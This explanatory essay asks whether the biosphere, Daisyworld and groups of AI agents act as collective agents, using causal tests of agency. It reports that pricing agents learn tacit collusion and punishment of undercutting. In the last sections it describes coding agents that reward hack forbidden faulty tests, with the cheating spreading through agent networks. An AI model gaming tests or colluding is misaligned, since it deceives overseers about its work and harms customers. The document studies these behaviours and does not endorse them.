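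Sergio Rubin and colleagues applied the theory to the Earth in *Future climates* (2020). They treated the metabolic rates of living things as the system's internal states and sunlight at the Earth's surface as its external states. The sensory states were temperature changes driven by the oceans, and the active states were changes in the greenhouse effect and in how much sunlight the planet reflects. On this account, the biosphere infers what the sun is doing and adjusts the climate in response.

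Montgomery and Hipólito (2023), in *Resurrecting Gaia*, also apply active inference to the planet. They regard Gaia as a perspective rather than a hypothesis, and say we should judge it by its usefulness, including how well it explains phenomena and produces new facts. They say it can at worst be "unpragmatic, but not false". They compare it to treating someone in the street as one person, when we could also describe the same body as a community of over 40 trillion microorganisms.

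Comparing Gaia to a person favours Gaia too much. Treating someone as a person is useful because nobody could predict what they will do by tracking trillions of microbes. Climate scientists, however, can use feedback models without tracking every organism. If usefulness is the standard, the Gaia perspective has to be more useful than those models. It can fail that test even if a perspective cannot be false.

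Active inference also fits too many systems to single out the biosphere. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* uses the free energy principle and describes it as applying to any system stable enough for observers to identify over time. A planet whose temperature depends only on volcanoes, rain and rock meets that description.

The theory also leaves little room for agents that are wrong about the world, such as the insects that lay their eggs on car bonnets. Biehl and Virgo note that the original work on the free energy principle derives a system's supposed model from the behaviour of its actual environment, so the model cannot differ from that environment.

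Some supporters of the principle accept that it needs a further distinction. *The Markov blankets of life* separates "mere" active inference from "adaptive" active inference, and argues that only the adaptive kind makes a system autonomous. Drawing a Markov blanket around the biosphere cannot show that the biosphere is adaptive in this sense, because one can draw a blanket around a lifeless planet too.

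## Asking what the system would do if its actions had other effects

If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, a thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was too cold, making the room colder. A person working the heater by hand would soon notice and switch it off. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as anything that would change its *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects.

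The definition handles some cases where tests based on prediction fail. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any agent could, so treating it as an agent might describe its behaviour well. But the rock would not grow if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if its customers became more sensitive to it. Kenton and colleagues add that measures based on shorter descriptions fail when a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, because a description of that choice cannot be shortened.

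### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Suppose the ice becomes so slippery that $p$ falls to 0.25. The mouse now usually ends up on the side it did not choose, so its best policy is to choose left in order to reach the right. This change does to the mouse what rewiring the heater does to the thermostat, and a mouse that learns to choose left passes the test.

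To make the test exact, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the ordinary one depends on the others. The mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese are ordinary variables. The matching mechanism variables are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the likely location of the cheese. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed and sees whether the policy changes. The changed mechanism has to stay in place for many trials, because a mouse cannot learn much from one.

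Cutting links between the variables then shows what the policy is for. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so reaching a certain square is only a means to getting the cheese. If its choices had no effect on anything, it would have no reason to adapt to where the cheese was. If a response would continue without its effects, it is not directed at them. For example, a puddle would shrink in hot weather even if its size had no effect on the temperature.

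### The thermostat and its designers

The thermostat alone fails the test, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) similarly. A trained program's policy is usually fixed, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so they count the training process as the agent.

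Some systems can adapt without their makers changing them. Ashby's homeostat, for example, would rewire itself if someone connected it to an aeroplane's ailerons the wrong way round. Language models can learn some things from their instructions after training, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective*. They also note that adaptation can be fast, as when a cold person puts on a coat, or slow, as when a species evolves warmer fur. A system might therefore fail the test over an hour but pass it over a million years.

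It is not always clear what counts as a policy. In a comment on Zachary Kenton's 2022 forum post about *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is one, and doubted that the question has an objectively right answer. He thought the definition made it clearer how hard it is to identify agents. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, replied that humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned.

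Everitt's reply makes the history of selection relevant again, at least for reflexes. The biosphere had no designer and did not evolve by competing with other biospheres, so it could not have inherited agency from design or selection. It would have to adapt by itself to pass the test.

The result also depends on which variables an observer includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer and the correctness of its readings. An observer who includes all three will find that the designer chose the blueprint to get correct readings. If the observer leaves out the blueprint, the choice of thermometer looks like the decision, and if the observer leaves out the readings, producing a certain kind of thermometer looks like the goal. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable. The revised abstract, in *Discovering Agents (Abstract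 Reprint)*, says the method detects agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

### When one agent is a faithful summary of many

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends this approach to groups. It compares a detailed model, which includes every member of the group, with a simpler one that may contain a single decision-maker. It counts the group as a collective agent if the simpler model faithfully summarizes the detailed one.

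A summary is faithful if it gives the right answer about changes as well as about normal behaviour. Let $V$ be the variables of the detailed model and $y$ a change to some of its mechanisms. Let $\tau$ translate the detailed variables into the variables $V^*$ of the simple model, and let $\omega$ translate the change. The summary is faithful if

$$P\big(\tau(V) \mid \text{change } y\big) = P^*\big(V^* \mid \text{change } \omega(y)\big)$$

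for every change that $\omega$ can translate. In other words, making a change in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same answer as making the equivalent change in the simple model. This relation is a form of *causal abstraction*.

Jørgensen and colleagues also need a test for whether the decision-maker in the simple model is an agent. They mainly use *best response*, which means choosing the policy that gives the highest expected value of some utility function, given what everything else is doing. This condition alone is too weak, because any policy is a best response for a utility function that values every outcome equally. They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose policy also differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock in the pipe fails this second condition, so it is at most a trivial agent.

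### A pair that pursues what neither part pursues

Many reinforcement learning programs consist of an *actor* and a *critic*. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither part maximises the reward itself. The critic is scored only on accuracy, so it does as well by correctly predicting a low reward as a high one. The actor's score depends on the critic's prediction and stays the same if a high prediction turns out to be false.

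Suppose the actor has two actions, 0 and 1, and the world can end up in state 0 or state 1. Action $a$ leads to state 1 with probability $s_a$. The chance of a reward is $r_0$ in state 0 and $r_1$ in state 1. The critic's most accurate prediction for action $a$ is then

$$Q(a) = (1 - s_a)\,r_0 + s_a\,r_1$$

This is also the expected reward from that action, so an actor that picks the action with the larger $Q(a)$ always maximizes expected reward. For example, let $r_0 = 0.2$, $r_1 = 0.8$, $s_0 = 0.1$ and $s_1 = 0.7$. The predictions are 0.26 for action 0 and 0.62 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If someone swaps the effects of the two actions, the predictions swap too, and the actor chooses action 0.

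If the critic's predictions stayed frozen, the actor would continue to choose action 1 after the swap, so the pair adapts to what its actions do, although the actor alone does not. Kenton and colleagues suggested describing the pair as one agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that a model with a single reward-maximising agent is a faithful summary. An analyst who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence the state or the reward.

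Parts that share a goal do not always form a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 point if they both choose 0, 2 points if they both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both. Two separate agents can also get stuck both choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. Treating the pair as one agent rules out this outcome, so it does not describe them accurately. If each agent expected the other to respond to its choice, both would choose 1, and the pair would count as a collective agent.

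Sharing a goal is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for collective agency. The original method of Kenton and colleagues groups decisions by the goal they serve, so when a person and a robot assistant share a goal, it counts them as one agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is an error.

### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues used a simulation to test how well a one-agent model fits larger groups. They created five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country voted on how much to pollute. Citizen $i$ of country $c$ had the utility function

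$$U_{ci} = a_{ci}\,q_c - b_{ci}\,q_c^2 - d_{ci}\,Q^2$$

where $q_c$ is the country's pollution and $Q$ is the total for all five countries. The first two terms give the citizen's benefit from local pollution, which eventually shrinks as pollution rises. The last term is the harm from the total.

The researchers then lowered the value that individual citizens placed on polluting, as a tax or a campaign might, and worked out how each country's pollution would change. They wanted to know whether a model with only five agents could predict the result. It gave each country a utility function of the same form, with its own constants $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$. A country that maximised this function would choose

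$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q$$

The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to learn how changes in the citizens' preferences altered each country's ratio $A_c/B_c$, then tested it on 500 new examples. Their baseline always predicted that pollution levels would stay the same. The table shows the average errors, summed over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
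|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, and a system of payments gives them an incentive to be honest. The country then chooses the pollution level that maximizes its citizens' total utility. This total has the same mathematical form as the utility function that the model assigns to a country, so the one-agent description is exact by construction. The good result therefore mainly shows that the neural network learned well.

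The result for median voting is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that a country would behave as if it had a utility function of this form. Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides for the country. The preferences behind the decision change with each draw, so the model has no stable preferences to learn. Some of the large error is due to chance, since no model could predict who would be drawn.

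The simulated citizens were the same under all three rules, so how closely a country resembled a single agent depended on how it combined their preferences. Similarly, studying only the parts of an undesigned system may not reveal whether the whole acts as one agent.

### Parts that never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a theorem that rules out collective agency in some groups. It applies under these conditions:

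- The simple model is a faithful summary, and every change that one can make to its mechanisms corresponds to some change in the detailed model.
- The summary keeps all the information about the inputs to the supposed agent's decision.
- Every part that makes up the supposed agent has a mechanism that stays the same, whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

If all three conditions hold, the group is at most a trivial agent. For example, combining a thousand ordinary thermostats does not create a non-trivial agent. The theorem does not apply to the actor and critic because both adapt, the critic to the effects of actions and the actor to the critic.

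The condition about information matters because a careless summary can make a fixed rule look flexible. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on below 15 °C, but an observer records only whether the room is "cold", meaning below 20 °C. In a mild autumn, most cold readings are 17 °C and the heater is usually off. In winter, most are 12 °C and the heater is usually on. The observer might wrongly conclude that the thermostat's rule had changed.

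### Daisyworld with the effect reversed

Neither paper discusses Daisyworld, so this application of their test is new. Watson and Lovelock ran the necessary experiment in 1983, when they reversed the effect of their black daisies. They supposed that warm air rising over these daisies formed white clouds with an albedo of 0.8, higher than that of the white daisies. The black daisies were still warmer than the white ones, but now they cooled the planet.

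Both kinds of daisy now cooled the planet, and the black daisies grew better in the cold because they were warmer than the white ones. The white daisies died out, although nobody had deliberately suppressed them, and the black daisies then regulated the temperature on their own. Watson and Lovelock concluded that the planet was more stable with daisies than without them, whatever the direction of the feedbacks.

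They explained this by the shape of the growth curve. Daisies that cool the planet can settle on the cold side of their best temperature, and daisies that warm it can settle on the hot side. In both cases, any further spread slows their own growth. Arthur describes black daisies without clouds this way, with the planet settling between their best temperature and the highest they can survive. An ordinary thermostat has no such alternative, because its rule opposes a change in temperature only if the heater heats.

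Daisyworld therefore adjusts to a reversal that would make a thermostat fail, but it does not return to the same temperatures. The original model's fixed temperatures depend on both kinds of daisy surviving. When only one kind is left, its growth rate and the amount of bare ground can both change as the sun brightens, so the temperatures change too. The temperature of the bare ground was the only candidate for an exact goal that had passed the feedback test. The clouds rule it out, which leaves only a broad outcome, a planet on which daisies can live.

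### What counts as Daisyworld's policy

Whether Daisyworld passes the test depends on what counts as its policy. If the policy is the mix of daisies, then the policy changed from black and white to black alone when the clouds appeared, and the planet stayed habitable. By the informal definition, this looks like an agent adapting to the new effects of its actions.

But the mix would also change if it had no effect on the planet. Suppose each daisy's colour altered only its own temperature. Black daisies would still take over when the planet was cold, and white ones when it was hot. Like the shrinking puddle, the mix responds to the temperature whether or not it influences it. *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld* provides further evidence that the mix is not directed at regulation. In a version of the model with an additional grey daisy, grey daisies alone can form a stable population even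 though they do nothing to regulate the temperature.

The policy could instead be the growth rule, which sets how fast a daisy grows at each temperature. This makes for a better comparison with the thermostat. After someone rewires the heater, the heater stays on longer, but the thermostat's rule is the same. Likewise, the clouds changed which daisies survived, but not how any daisy responded to temperature. On this reading, Daisyworld has not adapted its policy, and the theorem explains why its daisies cannot jointly form a non-trivial agent, as long as the summary keeps the local temperatures and the current area of each kind of daisy. If the summary kept only the planet's mean temperature and the final mix of daisies, the relation between the two would change after the clouds formed. An observer could mistake this change for a new policy, as with the thermostat in cold rooms.

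Arthur gives a different reason for caution about the planetary level. One can describe Daisyworld through its individual daisies or through its overall albedo, which he treats as a feature that selection builds cumulatively. He admits that the planetary description adds little in this case.

### If the daisies can evolve

The growth rule is fixed only because the 1983 model has no mutation. In later versions, the daisies' colour or preferred temperature can evolve.

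Daisyworld would still fail the test if its daisies could evolve new colours. Selection favours a colour for its effect on the daisy's own temperature, not the planet's. If clouds made dark daisies cool the planet, dark mutants should still spread when the planet was cold, because their colour would still warm them, and they would cool the planet further.

The growth rule changes if the daisies' preferred temperature can evolve. *Darwinian Daisyworld* (Robertson and Robinson, 1998) interprets the loss of regulation in its model as a sign of a trade-off between organisms' ability to regulate their environment together and their ability to adapt to it. When daisies come to prefer the existing temperature, like a thermostat that resets its dial to match the room, their policy adapts but the planet loses any target temperature it had.

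This result does not hold in every model. *A Biotic Habitable Zone* (2023) simulated microbes and found example planets where communities regulated the temperature when species could prefer different temperatures, but failed when all species preferred the same one. *Mutation of albedo and growth response produces oscillations in a spatial Daisyworld* (Wood, Ackland and Lenton, 2006) let colour mutate as well as preferred temperature, and the temperature oscillated.

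| What counts as the policy | Does it adapt? | Is it directed at a planetary outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of daisies | Yes, white daisies die out when clouds form | No, the mix would respond even if it had no effect on the planet |
| A fixed growth rule | No | No |
| Colour that can mutate | Yes, to its effect on the daisy itself | No |
| A preferred temperature that can mutate | Yes, towards existing conditions | No, and regulation may improve, oscillate or disappear |

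The real biosphere would probably fail this test for the same reason as the mix of daisies. Organisms affect the climate mostly through by-products, which they would keep producing even if the effects were different. Microbes kept releasing oxygen while it poisoned other forms of life, because the reaction that produced it gave them energy. If dimethyl sulphide warmed the sea instead of cooling it, algae that make the gas because it helps them in other ways would probably keep making it.

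Over much longer periods, sequential selection might replace a harmful arrangement with a more stable one. The biosphere and this process, taken together, would then adapt to changed effects, somewhat as a thermostat and its designers would. But sequential selection has no target comparable to the designers' goal of keeping the room warm.

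## Goals in groups of AI agents

Daisies follow fixed rules, but AI agents can learn, read one another's work and change their plans. A group of them could therefore pass tests that the biosphere fails.

A group of AI agents is only partly undesigned, because developers train each agent and users give it instructions. But nobody may have planned what the agents do together. For example, two rival shops might each buy pricing software and instruct it to earn as much as it can, without the shops or the software companies deciding how the two programs should respond to each other. If the programs settle on a high price and return to it after every disturbance, they form an *AI ensemble*, a group of AI agents whose interaction produces behaviour that no one specified for the group.

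Some AI safety researchers worry that a group of AI agents could itself become an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues call this a "super-agent", which several simpler systems form by accident and which has abilities and goals that none of them has alone. Lewis Hammond, one of those colleagues, had already raised the danger in a 2025 report on the risks of multi-agent systems, written with other researchers. Tests of single agents might never reveal a goal that belongs to the group. New abilities in the group would not be enough to show that it had such a goal. Agents might combine individually harmless skills to carry out a cyberattack, but the goal would be a person's if that person had asked for the attack.

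### Given, copied and group-only goals

People can mean three different things when they say that a group of agents has a goal:

- A *given* goal is one that someone gave to every member, as when a user tells ten agents to find the same number.
- A *copied* goal starts with one or a few members and spreads to the others through contact.
- A *group-only* goal belongs to the whole group and to none of its members. The actor and critic's goal of maximising reward is an example.

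Separating the members of a group helps to distinguish goals given by users, goals copied from other agents, and goals that only the group has. An agent working alone keeps a goal that its user gave it. It may also keep a copied goal, but it would not have acquired that goal without contact with other agents. A group-only goal disappears, because no single member ever had it. The worry about super-agents mainly concerns group-only goals. Behaviour can also spread without any goal, as yawning does, so evidence that agents copied a behaviour is not by itself evidence that they copied a goal.

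### Two programs that keep prices high

Economists have studied the two shops' situation in detail. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two pricing programs in a simulated market where each sold one product. If the sellers charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

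The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the seller's profit is $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$. The table shows why high prices are hard to maintain.

| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.700 | 1.925 | 0.410 | 0.220 |

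If both sellers charge the competitive price of 1.473, neither can gain by being the only one to change its price. They earn the most in total when both charge the monopoly price of 1.925, but each could then earn more for a while by undercutting the other.

The programs used *Q-learning*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run profit from charging price $a$ when the previous period's prices were $s$. There were 15 permitted prices, so $s$ could take 225 values. After each period, a program updated one entry:

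$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program has just earned and $s'$ is the new pair of prices. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the weight of new experience, and $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually charged the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tried a random one, less often over time. It started with no information about the market and could not communicate with its rival.

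After hundreds of thousands of periods, the pairs were earning 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that monopoly prices would have brought. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the undercutting program lost money overall. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

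The pairs pass the feedback test. They recover from a disturbance, and in 92 per cent of sessions they reached the same long-run prices from every possible starting point. They also meet Nagel's independence condition, because the programs' tables could have held responses that made the disturbance worse. But the test does not show whether a pair's goal is high joint profit or just its usual prices.

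### What the price wars are for

If a pair of pricing programs pursued joint profit, it should react differently to a price cut than to a price rise. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off price wars. Some of their programs settled on outcomes worse than competition and penalised departures from those outcomes.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of pricing programs and then switched off learning. Their pairs reacted to a forced price cut much as the original ones had. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its price in 960 of the pairs, typically from about 1.78 to 1.51. In 914 pairs, every combination of prices led back to the same resting point or cycle, so the return to usual prices after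 a price cut is weak evidence of a threat against undercutting.

The threat was also a poor one. The single-period price cut that Calvano and colleagues tested lost money in 92 per cent of the new pairs, but the best strategy against a partner's fixed responses, which the programs had never found, raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Holding the partner's responses fixed also avoids the difficulty that Rajcic and Søgaard raised about agents that respond to one another, because the best strategy then has to account for only 225 situations.

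Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next paired programs from different training runs, again with learning off. The average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Most of the coordination disappeared, even though the programs had the same design and the same kind of training. They call the coordination "a property only the pair has".

This shows that a pattern can exist only at the level of the group, but not that a goal can. Joint profit, the obvious candidate for the goal, predicts the pairs' behaviour badly. It does not explain why a pair starts a price war when one seller raises its price. It also does not fit what happened when Calvano and colleagues gave the sellers different costs. The pair would have earned most if the more efficient seller had sold more and the other less, but the programs settled on prices that gave the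 less efficient seller a disproportionate share of the gains.

The selection test gives a similar answer. Trial and error preserved the responses that had seemed to increase a program's own profit. The function of these responses may therefore be to earn money for each program, but no process selected pairs of programs by their combined profit.

The result of the adaptation test depends on whether the programs are still learning. The programs in a frozen pair never change their rules, so by the theorem of Jørgensen and colleagues the pair is at most a trivial agent. Pairs that keep learning do adapt. When Calvano and colleagues gave programs new partners and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. But each program was adapting to its new rival to increase its own profit, so the recovery does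 not show that the pair was pursuing a joint goal.

### Markets run by language models

Q-learning is too slow for most real shops, but language models can set prices without long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told each agent to maximise its own firm's long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or saying that the rival was a machine. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and the same happened with GPT-5.2 in a later version of the study.

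Small changes in the instructions affected the agents' profits. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, while another pointed out that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought the agents close to monopoly profits. Fish and colleagues also rewound some sessions and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, which led the agent to charge more. Each agent's own reasoning about avoiding price wars therefore explains part of the coordination without a group goal.

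*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets of four sellers, using the cheapest models from four providers. Some markets used one model throughout and others mixed them. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows the share of the extra monopoly profit that the sellers earned, averaged over 20 runs.

| Models in the market | Share of extra profit | Average price |
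|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The combination of Gemini and Claude had an average price within 0.03 of the monopoly price. This looks like the result of a shared goal, but simple habits may explain it. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude agent at exactly 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped moving. After that, the agents responded to a new undercut with a price cut only about one time in five, so prices stayed high more because agents left them unchanged than because they punished undercutting.

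In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price never came down from 3.00. Each seller then earned

$$(3-1) \times \frac{e^{-4}}{4e^{-4} + 1} \approx 0.034$$

compared with 0.081 at the competitive price and 0.201 at the monopoly price. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A group that pursued joint profit would have lowered its prices, and so would a competent seller acting alone. The opening price and the tendency to stop adjusting predict this outcome, while a goal of joint profit does not.

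In 14 of the 20 runs with GPT agents, prices instead drifted well above the monopoly level, because the agents tried to stay close to their rivals' prices and followed whichever rival had moved last. Customers paid more than a well-run cartel would have charged, yet the sellers earned little, so a group of agents can do harm that serves no goal of the group.

### Ten agents looking for one number

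Coordination is easier to study when everyone knows what the group is supposed to achieve. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a game in which each agent guessed a whole number and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

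Agents that all reason alike do badly when their guesses must add up to a target number. Ten identical whole-number guesses can never add up to 304, for example, because their total is always a multiple of ten. If every agent lowers its guess when told the total is too high and raises it when told the total is too low, the total tends to swing back and forth. To reach the target, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

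Riedl looked for *synergy*, information that several things provide only in combination. A staircase light with a switch on each floor is a simple example. The position of one switch does not reveal whether the light is on, but the positions of both do, so the pair has one bit of synergy. For two agents $i$ and $j$, Riedl divided the information that their current guesses $X_i$ and $X_j$ give about their next guesses, $T$, into four parts:

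$$I(\{X_i, X_j\};\,T) = U_i + U_j + R + S$$

$U_i$ and $U_j$ are what each agent's guess reveals alone, $R$ is the overlap that either would reveal, and $S$ is the synergy. Another measure applies to the whole group. Let $V_t$ be the amount by which the total misses the target in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ agent $k$'s guess. Riedl calculated

$$I(V_t;\,V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t};\,V_{t+1})$$

This is positive if the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the individual guesses do, taking each guess separately and adding up the amounts.

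Riedl tested 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona with an occupation, a personality and values. In the third, they received a persona and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Riedl found synergy in all three conditions, although the evidence came from pooling many groups. On the whole-group measure, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, no more than would be expected by chance.

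The prompts had a clearer effect on how the agents coordinated. The guesses of three agents together helped predict the group's next error only in groups whose agents were told to think about the others. Personas made the agents behave more differently from one another, and the instruction to think about the others turned these differences into steady roles. Yet groups in all three conditions found the target about equally often. Synergy alone did not predict success, and helped only in combination with overlapping information, which Riedl interprets as a sign that the agents were aligned on the same objective.

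Finding the number was a given goal, since every agent's instructions stated that goal. The synergy shows that the agents' guesses depended on one another, but the staircase light also has synergy and has no goal. A group that kept missing its target in a complicated way could also have high synergy. Riedl warns against treating synergy as evidence of sophisticated cognition, because it also arises in simple learning systems and in contagion.

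### How cheating spreads

In Riedl's game, the agents shared a goal from the start. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied behaviour that spread from agent to agent even though every agent's instructions forbade it. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They could accept the failure or report the faulty test, but the rules forbade writing code just to pass it.

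In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In a later one, agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code. The cheating rate was 94 per cent among agents that saw a cheat the system had marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent among those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same model. Each agent could see six neighbours' previous code, but not whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where the honest agents kept quiet, cheating on one problem rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Apart from the planted cheat, nobody controlled who had a cheating neighbour, so the team experiments,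 which changed only what agents saw, are better evidence that exposure caused the cheating.

This could look like a group that has adopted the goal of beating the test. Several of the results suggest a habit instead:

- On the other problem that Vaid gave to the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A group determined to pass the tests should have tried to cheat on both.
- Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings, which kept cheating at 12 per cent instead of 30. Vaid reports no sign that the network worked around them.
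- Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, at a rate of 70 per cent against 32 per cent for the comparison group. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. The tendency mostly stayed with the individual agent.

The cheat gave agents both a method and a kind of permission. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 per cent to 68 per cent, so permission mattered, but most agents used the method without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that saw them still cheated. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated after reading a single sentence explaining that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Before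 any contact with other agents, each agent probably already wanted its work to be accepted.

Something like natural selection acted on the cheats in these experiments. Agents copied cheats written by other agents 48 times out of 84, compared with 11 for cheats written by the experimenters. The cheats thus varied, some spread better than others, and the copies resembled the originals. On the selected-effects account, if a cheat spreads because it passes the faulty test, passing the test could be its function. As with Doolittle's song and its singers, this function would belong to the cheat and not to the network of agents.

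### Whether shared training explains the coordination

A sceptic can reply to the worry about super-agents that the members of an ensemble act alike because they come from the same few companies, learned from similar text and often have the same instructions. Four copies of Gemini can all open at 3.00 without agreeing to do so.

Good evidence supports part of this reply. In Lee's experiment, the model largely determined how a single-model market behaved. In Vaid's, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Researchers have also had little chance to observe anything else, because, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out, most pricing studies use identical or nearly identical agents. In its own model, high prices are harder to maintain when one seller is less patient than the other,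 because the impatient one has more to gain from undercutting.

But similarity alone cannot explain why the Q-learning pairs coordinated. Programs from separate runs were as alike as programs from the same run, yet they coordinated far less well. The successful partners had already interacted with each other. Mixing language models did not reliably break up coordination. Across all of Lee's mixed markets, the sellers earned 31 per cent of the extra monopoly profit, compared with 40 per cent in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee found that which models were combined mattered more than how many there were.

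Prices also depend on how firms connect a model to the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared agents that set a price every period after reading the full price history with agents that received summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only occasionally. The agents that set a price every period could keep prices high when they played against others of the same kind. With the agents that received summaries, prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that the model and the prompt are not enough to predict the outcome.

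Even when shared training explains the coordination, the group may still be a collective agent. An animal's cells act together largely because they have the same genes, and this is a reason to treat the animal as one agent. A better argument against a collective agent is that the members' own goals and habits already predict what the group does. This is true in the cases so far, but it has to be shown again for each new group.

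### The verdicts and what would change them

| Group | Feedback | Selection | Prediction | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning pair | Passes, but may only be restoring its usual prices | Each program learned from its own profit | Joint profit predicts poorly | Only while learning is on, and for each program's own profit |
| Language-model sellers | Weak once prices settle | None among markets | Joint profit fits some markets and fails in others | Not tested as a group |
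| Guessing group | Partial, towards a given goal | None among groups | Not compared with simple rules for each agent | Not tested |
| Cheating network | No sign of it | Acts on the cheats | Exposure to cheats predicts better | No sign of it |

For the Q-learning pairs, the best experiment would make joint profit conflict with each program's own profit. Experimenters could leave learning on and choose costs so that the pair earned the most when one program gave up most of its sales. A program that gave up those sales at its own expense would be serving the pair. If the programs switched roles after the experimenters swapped their costs, that would be strong evidence for a goal that only the group has.

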